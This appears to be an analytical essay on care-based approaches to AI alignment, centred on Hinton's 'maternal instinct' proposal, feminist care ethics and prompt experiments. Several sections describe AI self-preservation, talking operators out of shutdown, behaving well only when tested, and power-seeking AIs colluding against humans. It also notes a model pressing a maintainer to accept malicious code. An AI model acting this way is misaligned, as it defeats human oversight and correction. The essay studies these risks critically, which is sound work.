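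Thirty-five people accepted invitations to two workshops in Hawaii in 2019, which took the idea further. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), by the working group of the same name, contains seven guidelines for designing AI, though not superintelligence in particular. They ask designers to work with specific communities, to make systems accountable to those communities first, and to consider the whole life of a machine, from the mining of its materials to their return to the earth. As with deepfakes, people who have suffered from others' control want more control themselves, and one guideline insists that Indigenous communities "must control how their data is solicited, collected, analysed and operationalized".

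The group states that there is no single "Indigenous perspective", and the collection supports this. It includes a short story by Michael Running Wolf, an engineer who is Northern Cheyenne, about a Hawaii that has regained its independence. Every visitor must use an AI guide, which penalises them for speaking other languages in most public places and uses social credit scores to encourage respect for local culture. The story shows that Indigenous writers do not imagine only gentle machines. It can be read as a picture of a small nation trying not to lose its land a second time.

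### A person through other people

Ubuntu is an ethical tradition of southern Africa, often summed up in the Zulu saying that a person is a person through other people. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in African thought people achieve personhood by taking part in a community, and can fail to achieve it. In much Western philosophy, by contrast, a being is a person because it can reason.

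Sabelo Mhlambi used this difference in a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. He argued that AI inherited the Western definition of a person as a rational individual, which colonisers used to deny that Africans were fully human. He proposed judging automated systems by what they do to relationships, so a lending program that cuts poor people off from everyone else could be wrong even if its predictions were accurate. Mhlambi was writing about systems that make decisions about people now, but his argument also applies to superintelligence. If reasoning isn't what makes a person, the first step of Aristotle's and Galton's ranking fails, and a machine that reasons far better than anyone isn't a greater person and has no better claim to rule.

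Ubuntu has critics in Africa too. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that Menkiti made the community too powerful, and that people have rights and capacities that don't depend on its approval. The objection gets stronger if a superintelligence controls the community's standards, because a machine that decided who had contributed enough to count as a person would be a tyrant, even if it talked about relationships.

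Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, drew on African ethics in a 2021 essay to argue that AI shouldn't be designed to maximise utility, meaning the total balance of good over bad for everyone. His reasons include human dignity, which forbids sacrificing one person for a slightly larger total, and the duty to put one's own family first. Safety researchers also distrust machines that maximise a single quantity, though their reason is instrumental convergence. Metz's point about family is harder to apply to a superintelligence. A daughter who looks after her own parents first does no harm, because other parents have their own children to look after them. If there were only one superintelligence, people outside its family would have nobody of comparable power to turn to.

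## Should a superintelligence be like a mother?

Geoffrey Hinton wants a superintelligence to look after everyone as a mother looks after her children, whereas Metz's dutiful daughter looks after her own parents. Hinton proposed this in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, and has repeated it in many talks since.

### The proposal

Egan reported for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton, speaking in Las Vegas, said technology companies were trying to keep humans "dominant" over "submissive" machines. He expected this to fail because the machines would be much smarter. He said any capable AI agent would soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence. He therefore wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would care about people even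 after it had surpassed them. He said he didn't know how to do this technically.

Hinton explained this view more fully in an interview that Zhao (2025) published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said technology bosses picture themselves in charge of a brilliant executive assistant, "probably female", who does all the work while they take the credit. He called the wish to keep AI subservient "a sort of classic male view of the world", which is close to what many feminist critics say.

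He argues that AI much smarter than people won't stay submissive. He says developers should copy the relationship between a mother and her baby, because it is the only known case of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one. He also argues that an AI that cared about people would keep caring even if it could rewrite its own code, because it would see that losing the care would hurt them.

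In the interview Hinton said he had held this view for only a few months and hadn't read all the earlier work. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that he called it "the best I can do here, so far" in Toronto in April 2026. He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but argued in the Toronto talk that more powerful AI is inevitable. ABC Color's Spanish-language article *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October he said people should think of AIs as mothers and not as "ridiculous assistants".

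### Would an AI outgrow submission?

Hinton's case against the off switch is mostly that a much smarter AI would talk the person in charge of the switch out of using it. He told Zhao that the AI might warn that the electricity would fail and people would starve. His example of such persuasion was the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Trump got other people to act just by talking to them.

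Trump's audience already agreed with him, whereas an AI would have to persuade someone on guard against it. When Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, the maintainer refused, but one refusal to a model far short of superintelligence doesn't prove much. Developers could also give the switch to people who never talk to the AI, although the AI might still persuade their bosses. In Hinton's example, the warning about electricity might also be true. If the power grid depended on the AI, an operator would be right to hesitate, however badly the AI argued.

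A bigger problem with Hinton's argument is that it supports obedience as well as care. He assumes a machine made to submit will want to escape control, but developers could try to make one that wants to obey. He expects care to last because an AI won't remove a desire it already has. That would protect a desire to obey just as well, so he needs some other reason to prefer care.

Hinton told Zhao that human values conflict, so asking an AI to fit them is like asking for a line parallel to two lines at right angles. An obedient AI would have to choose whose orders to follow, and an AI that acted as a mother to eight billion people would have the same problem. Hinton's example was people in the Middle East who disagree about whether it is right to bomb a city to kill one terrorist. An AI that cared about all of them would still have to decide whether to stop the bombing.

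### Is the baby in control?

At Starmus, Hinton said that a baby's crying can determine what its mother does, because her instinct pushes her to respond. This gives the baby influence but not control, since it can't correct, restrain or switch off its mother. Hinton has come close to admitting this, saying that he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can’t fire your mother" (quoted in Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*).

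A baby's crying can prompt its mother to act, but she decides what it means and what to do about it, and parents who are teaching a baby to sleep through the night sometimes ignore it. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1974 that natural selection gives mother and child partly opposed interests, since a mother does best by saving some effort for her other children, while each child does best by getting more than its share. His standard example is the conflict over weaning, which the mother usually wins.

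So the premise is better stated as the claim that motherhood is the only case in which a much more intelligent being reliably serves a much less intelligent one. This is still somewhat useful, if it's true.

LeCun has offered a counterexample to the original wording. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes him as pointing out that political, business and military leaders often have staff smarter than they are. Hinton can exclude these cases because the gap in intelligence is small, but he can't exclude *Ophiocordyceps*, a brainless fungus that makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite down on it, in a good position for the fungus to spread its spores. The fungus controls the ant far more completely than any baby controls its mother, and its control doesn't depend on care.

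Pets fit the reworded premise. In 2009 the biologist Karen McComb and colleagues found that some cats that want food add a sound like a baby's cry to their purr, and that people hear this purr as more urgent. Many owners would go without sleep for a sick cat, but they also neuter it, keep it indoors and decide when it should die, usually out of affection.

The law has a third case, the trustee who manages a fortune for an infant heir. A court of other adults can remove a bad trustee. Mothers also have relatives, doctors and social workers around them, so a baby's safety seldom depends on its mother's instincts alone. Hinton told Zhao that if a rogue AI mother wanted to harm the baby, the other AI mothers might play a similar role and keep her under control. But the babies couldn't tell whether the other mothers were doing this. And if companies trained all the mothers in similar ways, they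 would probably share the same faults.

### Would the care last?

Hinton asks people to imagine offering a mother the chance to turn off her maternal instincts. Most would refuse, he says, because they know the baby would suffer. A mother may wish she could sleep through the crying, but she wouldn't want to stop caring. Safety researchers know well the underlying argument that an agent will judge a change to its goals by the goals it has now.

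The argument applies to whatever goals the agent has, including flawed ones. If training produced a machine that cared about people in slightly the wrong way, the machine would preserve that flaw just as firmly. Hinton says both that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying and that she genuinely cares about the baby. A machine that had learned only to avoid the sound would have a reason to keep people quiet.

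Real mothers also vary more than the thought experiment suggests. Hinton says that maternal care is unconditional, and that mothers want the best for a disabled child who will never be as clever as they are. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence that a human mother's commitment to a newborn varies with how much food and help she has. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European mothers left huge numbers of babies at foundling homes, many out of desperation. But Hinton says only that "most" mothers, and most AI mothers, would keep the maternal instinct. The human species can survive some neglectful mothers because each harms only her own children, but one rogue superintelligence might harm everybody.

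An AI could also lose its care by accident while learning other things. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests this in a small simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water, and somebody must serve them within two steps. A "child" network can bring water or earn a reward by doing its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it first. During the child's upbringing, a "mother" network blocks harmful choices and teaches it to score each action by its immediate and later effects on the thirsty person. After that, the child acts without the mother.

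After that, a veto constrains the child. It may choose only among actions that score at least one half, or the least bad ones if none do. The veto held however large the reward for the child's own task became. Balogh also analysed a softer rule, which multiplied the child's reward by a factor for care, and found that a large enough reward could override it. In a second world, where the child had to prepare something to say and then say it, Balogh let the network's internal representation keep changing but rejected any update that would spoil its judgements about harm. The protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word.

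Balogh reports no general result on Hinton's prediction that the child would choose to keep its care. The guarantees hold only if the child can't tamper with the veto or with the rule that screens updates, but Hinton worries about a machine that could rewrite its own code. The guarantees also assume the child knows exactly what each action leads to. The experiment shows that a network can keep learning without losing care if something it can't tamper with protects that care.

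Hinton has pointed out a further difficulty, that an AI that notices it is being tested may behave well until the test is over. He calls this the "Volkswagen effect," after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, and it affects both his own proposal and Imran and colleagues' call for empathy. When someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he answered, "Not really." A year later there is Balogh's toy world, but IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) still reported that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first.

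### Guardrails instead of instincts

Balogh's veto looks more like LeCun's proposal than Hinton's. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* quotes a LinkedIn post in which LeCun called Hinton's idea "a simplified version" of his own "objective-driven AI". Engineers would hardwire a system so that it could only pursue the objectives people gave it, within built-in limits. LeCun's two main limits are submission to humans and empathy, and he would add many simple ones, such as not running people over. He compares these limits to the drives evolution gave animals, including the drive to protect their young.

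LeCun and Hinton agree less than LeCun implies, because LeCun still wants AI to submit to humans, which Hinton thinks is hopeless. Engineers can test LeCun's simple rules, for example by checking whether a car runs people over. But the rules are incomplete, because nobody would think to write one for every danger, such as the danger to each town below a dam. Empathy is supposed to cover the cases the rules miss, but hardwiring it is the same unsolved problem as building in a maternal instinct. A sensible developer might want rules for the dangers people can list and empathy for the rest.

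### Is there an instinct to copy?

Hinton's choice of the word "instinct" annoyed people who study parents. The journalist Chelsea Conaboy had argued in the New York Times in 2022 that men created the idea that women have a unique, selfless tenderness, "ready to go at the flip of a switch", and called it science. Harrison Dupré uses Conaboy's essay against Hinton in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, and adds that many women don't bond with their newborns straight away and that the bond often develops over time.

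*Is maternal instinct a misogynistic myth* (2022), on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, had already criticized the essay sharply. It complains that Conaboy ignores biology because of her ideology and never defines "maternal instinct", which could mean many things. The complaint about definition is fair. If the term means that women automatically know how to look after a baby and always want to, it describes nothing real. If it means that pregnancy and birth change a woman's hormones and brain in ways that affect how she responds to a baby, good evidence supports it, and Harrison Dupré also grants that pregnancy and parenthood alter the brain.

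Men's brains respond to parenthood too. In 2014 Eyal Abraham, Ruth Feldman and colleagues scanned new parents, including gay fathers who were raising babies without a mother. These fathers showed activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and vigilance, much like that of mothers who were the main carers. Across all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had stronger connections between the amygdala and a region involved in understanding other people. This correlation doesn't prove that childcare caused the stronger connections. But if care grows with practice, that is mildly encouraging for Hinton's idea, because engineers know more about training a system than about reproducing what evolution did to mammals.

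The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose objection Boran reports, argues that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee how it behaved once its incentives changed. The appeal to biology isn't decisive by itself, since machines can sometimes do what animals do by other means, as aeroplanes fly without feathers. The point about incentives is more serious. Tired parents keep caring for a baby partly because its distress physically hurts them, and anyone who builds an artificial mother has to find a substitute that works as well.

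The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the idea that AI developers are creating beings. He calls language models "interactive fiction" in a reply to Hinton, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*. Lichtenberg comments that if Marcus is right, much of the urgency fades. But a system can do harm whether or not it has experiences. If Marcus is right, "genuinely cares" could only mean that a machine reliably acts for people's good, including when nobody is checking. Balogh accepts this and describes the network's care as instinct-like only in function.

 

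### Babies who never grow up

Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his talk that motherhood was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said, speaking partly "as a mother", that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Hinton could answer that a superintelligence won't be a tool, and that people have to survive to have dignity. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said in Las Vegas. This assumes there are only two outcomes, which Harrison Dupré doubts. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, told the same conference that people should try to build collaborative relationships with AI.

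Li's objection also applies if Hinton's plan works. According to one of his slides in Toronto, AI mothers would want humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential". A baby can't vote, sign a contract or explain why its mother is wrong. Adults who depend on others can still make their own decisions. For example, someone who needs help getting dressed can choose the clothes and dismiss the helper. Babies also grow up, but people would presumably never catch up with a superintelligence, so its authority over them would have no natural end.

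Boran objects mainly to what the image implies for women. She calls it sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. *AI does not need “Mothers”. It needs maturity* (2025) accuses the field of dismissing ethics as "soft" for decades and then feminising care once the damage was plain. Boran also cites Fortune magazine's remark that Hinton wants to give AI the qualities of "traditional femininity". That phrase comes from the reporter, Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, not from Hinton.

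Hinton mocks executives for imagining AI as a female assistant, then replaces her with a mother who cares more about others than about herself. He has rejected dominance but kept the stereotype of a woman who exists to serve. His argument doesn't need the stereotype, since "devoted parent" could replace "mother" in all three premises. The stereotype is a good reason to change the word, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

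### Mothering as work

The American philosopher Sara Ruddick offered a better account of mothers in *Maternal Thinking* (1989). She defined a mother as anyone who takes responsibility for children's lives and makes caring for them a large part of his or her working life, so men can be mothers too. She kept the word "mother" because women had done most of the work, and "parent" would have hidden that.

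Ruddick thought mothering makes three demands: to keep the child alive, to help it grow, and to raise it in a way its community can accept. People learn to think like mothers by trying to meet these demands, much as scientists learn to think like scientists in a laboratory. Feelings aren't enough to meet them. She describes an exhausted woman, alone with a baby who wouldn't stop crying, who pictured throwing it out of the window. The woman rode a city bus back and forth with the baby through the night because she thought it would be safe around other people.

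On this account, developers would train a system in the work of caring, correcting it as it went, instead of looking for an instinct to install. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already suggested treating AI as the one being parented. It draws on the writer Alexis Pauline Gumbs, who describes mothering as a way for adults to unlearn domination by refusing to dominate children.

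Developers could also measure whether a system meets Ruddick's second demand. Doctors who have used a diagnostic system for a year, for example, should be better at diagnosis without it than they were before, or at least no worse. Her third demand would have to be reversed, with people setting the standards for the machine. A well-made system would help people watch it, much as the woman on the bus wanted witnesses.

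This version is less reassuring than Hinton's. People who learn a job can do it badly or give it up, and Ruddick acknowledged that mothers have great power over their children and are tempted to misuse it. She gives no reason to think that a baby controls its mother, or that care alone would keep a superintelligence safe. Her work supports the more modest claim that developers should train AI to care for people and help them grow, and should also keep the off switch.

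## What would AI built around care look like?

Ruddick was one of several feminist philosophers who, in the 1980s, based a theory of ethics on the work of looking after people. At least four proposals for AI now draw on that theory or on Buddhist ideas of compassion. Two exist only as theory. Officials in Taiwan have tried parts of a third, with people making the decisions. Researchers have tried the fourth on real AI models, but only by changing the models' instructions.

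### A different voice

Care ethics began with a dispute about how to score moral reasoning. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked people by how much they relied on abstract principles such as justice. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), Carol Gilligan, who had worked with him, described two eleven-year-olds considering whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Jake said yes, because a life is worth more than property. Amy looked for another way to get the drug, such as a loan, and worried about who would look after the wife if Heinz went to prison. Amy's answers scored a full stage below Jake's on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thought Amy was working on a different problem, how to meet the wife's need without damaging the relationships involved.

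Gilligan wrote that this voice was distinguished by its theme and not by gender, but many readers took her to be describing women. In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined the results of 113 studies and found that women used care reasoning more than men by about 0.28 standard deviations, a small difference.

In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher Nel Noddings described care as a relationship between two people. One person attends fully to the other and puts her own aims aside, and the care is complete only when the other person recognises it. The subtitle called this a "feminine" approach until the 2013 edition changed the word to "relational". Noddings denied that she had a duty to care for starving children on another continent, because they couldn't respond to her unless she abandoned people nearer home. A superintelligence might have time for everyone, so distance wouldn't limit it in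 the same way. But people who depend on it for everything may not dare to tell it that its care is bad.

### Tronto's phases of care

The political scientist Joan Tronto thought accounts like this relied too heavily on the mother-child relationship. She and Berenice Fisher defined care as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Tronto divided care into four phases and matched each with a moral quality. Suppose a city uses an AI system to look after its residents during a heatwave.

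"Caring about" means noticing a need, which takes attentiveness. During a heat wave, a system that counts emergency calls will miss people who are too confused by the heat to phone.

"Taking care of" means accepting responsibility for the need and deciding how to respond. If the system sends a good forecast to an office where nobody has the job of acting on it, the city hasn't reached this phase. Tronto places giving money in this phase, since money doesn't meet a need until somebody does the work.

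"Care-giving" is the work of caring, and it takes competence. If well-meaning volunteers deliver electric fans to rooms hotter than about 40°C, for example, the fans may make people hotter.

"Care-receiving" is the response of the person who gets the care, and the carer has to be responsive to it. A woman on the top floor may say that she already has a fan and needs someone to carry water up the stairs. Her answer shows that the city misjudged the need, so the process begins again.

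In *Caring Democracy* (2013) Tronto added "caring with", in which citizens share the work fairly and trust that others will look after them in turn. She had observed that powerful people tend to notice needs and decide how to meet them, but leave the hands-on work to others. She also warned that carers can become paternalistic or favour whoever is closest. Li's objection to Hinton's AI mothers concerned paternalism, and Metz's dutiful daughter illustrates favouritism.

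### Gopnik's carer

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, argues that care requires its own kind of intelligence, which AI research has neglected. Developers usually give an agent a goal and reward it for finding the means, whereas a caregiver takes on somebody else's goals. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) describes Gopnik's good caregiver as supporting the other person's growing ability to act independently, rather than aiming at an outcome chosen in advance. Brian Christian, who writes about AI, applies this both to developers, who raise an AI somewhat as parents raise a child, and to a more capable AI that might later look after them.

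One way to build such a carer would be to reward it for widening a person's options, whereas the robot in the earlier toy case kept its own options open. Information theorists call the measure of these options empowerment. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is log₂ n, where n is the number of situations the person can bring about. Someone in a wheelchair who can get into only one room has log₂ 1, or zero bits. If an assistant unlocks three more rooms, the figure rises to log₂ 4, or two bits.

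Yuqing Du and colleagues tested something similar in 2020. People steered a simulated lunar lander with help from an AI whose reward included an estimate of how much control they had, so the AI didn't need to guess where they wanted to land. The study is evidence for an idea related to Gopnik's, but only in one small game, and nobody has built the carer she describes.

The measure is also crude, since it counts four broom cupboards the same as four furnished rooms. People also often want to close options, for instance by getting married, and a good carer would understand this. Christian adds that carers often act against what people want at the moment in order to serve those people's "higher" purposes. Parents do this with small children, but a superintelligence that did it with adults would need some way to find out when it was wrong.

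### Tang's local guardians

Audrey Tang, the former Taiwanese minister who borrowed the word *kami* for a proposed kind of AI, wants many limited systems in place of one powerful carer. Tang and Caroline Green of Oxford discussed the plan in a podcast, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *6-Pack of Care* (2025). The official summary, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI*, credits Tronto's phases and turns them into six "packs":

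| Pack | What a builder would do |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Ask the people affected what they need before optimising anything |
| Responsibility | Make commitments that others can hold the builder to |
| Competence | Provide care that works in its setting, and resist manipulation |
| Responsiveness | Change the system when people say it has failed them |
| Solidarity | Give AI systems shared rules that make cooperation easy and keep them accountable |
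| Symbiosis | Keep each system tied to its community, with "enough" as its aim |

For the first pack, Tang recommends software such as Polis, which Taiwan used in 2015 to settle rules for Uber. People vote on one another's short statements but can't reply to them, and the software groups people who vote alike. It looks for statements that appeal to every group, roughly by taking the share of each group that agrees and multiplying those shares together.

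Suppose one group has 900 members and another has 100. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller one like a statement, it has 86.5 per cent support overall, but its score is the product of the two rates, 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. A statement that 70 per cent of each group likes scores 0.49 and ranks higher. The method protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also gives the larger group a veto. If the 900 are landlords and the 100 are tenants, a fair complaint about rents would score badly. Tronto's attentiveness would still require someone to notice that complaint.

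Taiwan's government later used a similar process against deepfake investment scams. By Tang's account, it sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to help set the agenda. Then 447 citizens, chosen to match the population, met online in 44 groups while AI software transcribed and summarised their discussions. More than 85 per cent supported the final proposals, which included making platforms liable for victims' losses, and legislators changed the law within months. This is good evidence that software can help people find agreement. But the citizens and legislators made the decisions, so the process didn't test whether an AI can care for people.

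Tang's kami are only a design so far. In a forum post, *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang compares them to the guardian spirit of a river, which has no ambition to manage the forest. Each would have a cap on its resources, an expiry date and an agreement not to expand, and would need fresh democratic approval to do anything new. Kami working together would follow shared rules, and the most local one able to solve a problem would handle it. Tang thinks Hinton's image of AI as a mother fails because parents and children live at similar speeds, while AI could be vastly faster than people.

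A commenter on the post replied that such a system would be unstable, because AIs that sought power would end up with more of it than those that didn't, and the strongest might make a deal that left humans out. Tang answered with the example of cancer research, where one kami could simulate protein folding and another could help laboratories share knowledge, but none would have the unlimited goal of curing cancer. The commenter still expected goal-seeking to grow in any strong system unless somebody could formally guarantee that it wouldn't. A second commenter thought this might happen slowly, because updating one enormous network could take so much energy that a collection of specialists would be more efficient.

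Neither side has evidence about systems this capable. Caps and expiry dates are forms of control, though, so they work only while something outside the AI enforces them. The owner of a data centre can do that today. According to the Oxford summary, an AI should accept "self-effacement" and put healthy relationships above its own survival. Instrumental convergence gives an agent reason to resist both, and the summary doesn't explain how to train an AI to do this. Tang's plan also needs other countries and companies to accept limits, because anyone who ignored them could build the single ruler the plan is meant to prevent.

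### Care as the driver of intelligence

In a 2022 paper in the journal *Entropy*, the Buddhist scholar Thomas Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and three colleagues proposed that care drives the growth of intelligence. They measure an agent by its "cognitive light cone", the region of space and time that its goals cover. A bacterium seeks nearby sugar in the next few minutes, while a person can work for something that will happen on another continent after she dies. The bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who vows to free all sentient beings from suffering, has the largest possible light cone. Doctor and colleagues argue that an agent that takes on more of others' distress has harder problems to solve and so becomes more intelligent. They recommend the bodhisattva's vow as a design principle for AI.

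The paper is theoretical, but a researcher could test its main claim by training two groups of agents, one in which each agent is responsible only for itself and one in which each is also responsible for its neighbours, then giving both groups the same unfamiliar puzzles. Intelligence might also lead to care, rather than the reverse, since an animal has to be fairly intelligent before it can worry about next year.

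Even if the claim is true, an agent with a wide light cone needn't be kind. A general planning an empire to last a thousand years has a very wide one. In a paper for a 2026 conference on general AI, Rousse argues that caring, in the sense of having things matter to you, is "morally neutral", and that drug cartels care about their business just as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its patients. Rousse says that ethical care also requires accountability, respect for autonomy, reciprocity and freedom from domination. The bodhisattva's kindness comes from the content of the vow, so a developer who adopted the principle would still have to build that content into the machine.

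In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues trace human morality to mammals' care for their young, which later extended to mates, relatives and groups. They want AI to develop a sense of self and empathy, but they keep outside supervision and leave final decisions to humans, because a machine that understands other minds well can also deceive them. They also expect humans and AI to shape their values together. But if AI helps change the values by which people judge it, a human veto protects people less than it seems to.

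### Buddhist principles in a prompt

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, building on Doctor's work, proposed four principles for "Contemplative AI." Mindfulness would make an AI watch its own reasoning for harmful subgoals. Emptiness would make it treat every belief and goal as provisional. Non-duality would stop it from drawing a sharp line between itself and others, and boundless care would make it treat others' suffering as a sign of its own error.

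Laukkonen and colleagues model emptiness mathematically by weakening an AI's prior beliefs. An AI that updates its beliefs normally multiplies its prior belief in something by the strength of the new evidence. They first raise the prior to a power α, which weakens it when α is below 1. Suppose an AI starts with odds of nine to one that a plan is safe, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the plan is dangerous. With α = 1, the odds fall to three to one, so it still thinks the plan is probably safe. With α = ½, the prior odds shrink to three to one before the update, and the evidence brings them to even. This would help an AI that was too attached to a bad goal, but it would loosen good commitments just as easily, including a commitment not to harm people, so the proposal depends heavily on boundless care.

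A developer could build these principles into a system's architecture, write them into a charter used in training, or reward reasoning that follows them. Laukkonen and colleagues describe all three methods but tested a quicker one, giving OpenAI's GPT-4o written instructions based on the principles. They sent it 100 harmful or risky requests from the AILuminate safety benchmark, each with and without the instructions. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100.

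The average score was 59.4 without the instructions and 74.7 with all four principles together, a difference of almost one standard deviation (d = 0.96). If the scores followed bell curves, an answer with the instructions would score higher than one without them about three times in four. Boundless care alone averaged 71.6. Emptiness alone averaged 64.7, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

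The scoring favoured the instructions, since "wisdom depth", "empathetic tone" and "constructive guidance" made up 40 per cent of the score. A gain of 38 points on those three would account for the entire difference even if the answers were no less harmful. The combined instructions also told the model to be honest about uncertainty, which was another of the judge's criteria. Laukkonen and colleagues needed a comparison prompt of similar length that only asked for careful, kind answers. Without one, the result doesn't show that Buddhist ideas caused the higher score.

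They also had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They report effect sizes (d) above 7 for cooperation. Differences between groups of people are almost never that large, but d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, and a language model given the same instructions repeatedly may answer nearly the same way each time. A very large d can therefore come from a small spread as well as from a large change in cooperation.

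In *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, the software developer Shimo tried a version of the prompt on three small models. Each model played 20 rounds against each of six fixed strategies. Two players who cooperated got 3 points each, and two who betrayed each other got 1 each. If only one betrayed, that player got 5 and the other got 0.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
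| Cooperation without the prompt | 52.5% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Cooperation with the prompt | 99.2% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| Effect size (d) | 1.11 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Cooperation with a constant betrayer, without the prompt | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Cooperation with a constant betrayer, with the prompt | 95% | 20% | 25% |

The prompt made Qwen 2.5 kinder but no better at judging its opponents. It lost 1 point to 96 against an opponent that always betrayed. It did much better against a wary opponent that betrayed once and then copied Qwen's last move. Cooperating throughout earned it 57 points there, while constant betrayal would have earned 20.

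Shimo suggests that smarter models resist such instructions. Running three models from two companies once each is not enough to establish this, and the effect was larger on GPT-4o-mini than on Qwen 3.5. The test does show that the result depends heavily on the model. Neither experiment involved a system capable of escaping its instructions, so neither is evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

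### Humans who serve ants

Suppose developers solved all of this and built a superintelligence devoted to people. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans whose whole purpose is to serve ants and tells their story in seven short memoirs.

In the first scenario, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study the world. When a disease kills the colonies, the humans carry on with their tasks. In the second, humans who enjoy killing anteaters breed them on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants can't understand what an anteater farm is. Other humans understand the disease but may only give the ants information, or may take only actions that an ant would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

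The later humans have more freedom. Some leave the ant hill exactly as it is and devote whole planets to defending it. Others obey a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences", which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer is writing about alignment, where the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than about good care as humans see it. But the stories also show a limit to care. In Tronto's fourth phase, the person receiving care shows the carer what went wrong. The ants can't do this when the problem is a fungus or an anteater farm, so the humans must either guess or give only help the ants can understand, which means letting them die of a curable disease.

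People have an advantage over ants because they can learn. A carer like Gopnik's would explain the fungus before treating it, and people could refuse whatever they didn't yet understand, though some might die during the delay. This works only if the gap in intelligence is small enough for people to understand the explanations. Conitzer thinks many alignment researchers have in mind a more modest AI, whose decisions people could judge with a lot of help. If the gap is as wide as the one between humans and ants, he says, much depends on whether there are moral facts that a superintelligence could discover for itself. Even if there are, he doubts people would accept the answer if it were to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with lizards.

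### Who keeps caring, and who gets replaced

Effective care from AI could also harm people by leaving them with nothing to do. Stuart Russell calls this danger "enfeeblement" and compares its victims to passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Russell is mainly concerned about people losing knowledge and independence. Rousse thinks people could also lose the ability to care about things, an ability that takes practice.

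Rousse describes four skills that care involves. People have to be open to being struck by something they didn't plan for, which is difficult when an app has already chosen their options. They have to put a vague worry into words, as women did when the phrase "sexual harassment" helped them organise against it. They have to commit without knowing how things will turn out. And they have to make requests, keep promises and repair what goes wrong between them. Rousse wants developers to ask whether a system helps people do these things or does them on their behalf. For instance, an assistant could ask a grieving man what he remembers about his friend instead of writing the condolence letter.

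Rousse offers no measurements. Washing machines removed a lot of work and freed time for other things without obviously making anyone care less. Researchers could assign some people an assistant that drafts their personal messages and others one that only asks questions, then compare how well the two groups had kept up their friendships after a year.

The advice to keep practising care is also more useful to some people than to others. An executive may need the reminder, but a woman who cleans houses all day and nurses her father at night doesn't. Neda Atanasoski, who studies technology and gender at the University of Maryland, told the Turkish news site bianet that society treats the tasks people most want to automate, such as cleaning and care of the elderly, as unskilled. Robots still struggle with some of this work, such as loading a dishwasher. Atanasoski says that these tasks have low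 status because women, people of colour and workers in poorer countries have done them, and that many take skill and creativity.

Atanasoski also argues that "automatic" systems hide the people behind them. According to bianet, workers in Nigeria and India film themselves doing housework to provide data for robotics companies. A company could advertise a caring AI trained on the work of people it paid badly and never mentioned. Such an AI could still be safe and worth building, since a robot may be better than no help for someone who lives alone. But a developer who takes Tronto seriously would also have to find out who does the caring now, pay them for what they teach the machine, and give them a say in how it is used.

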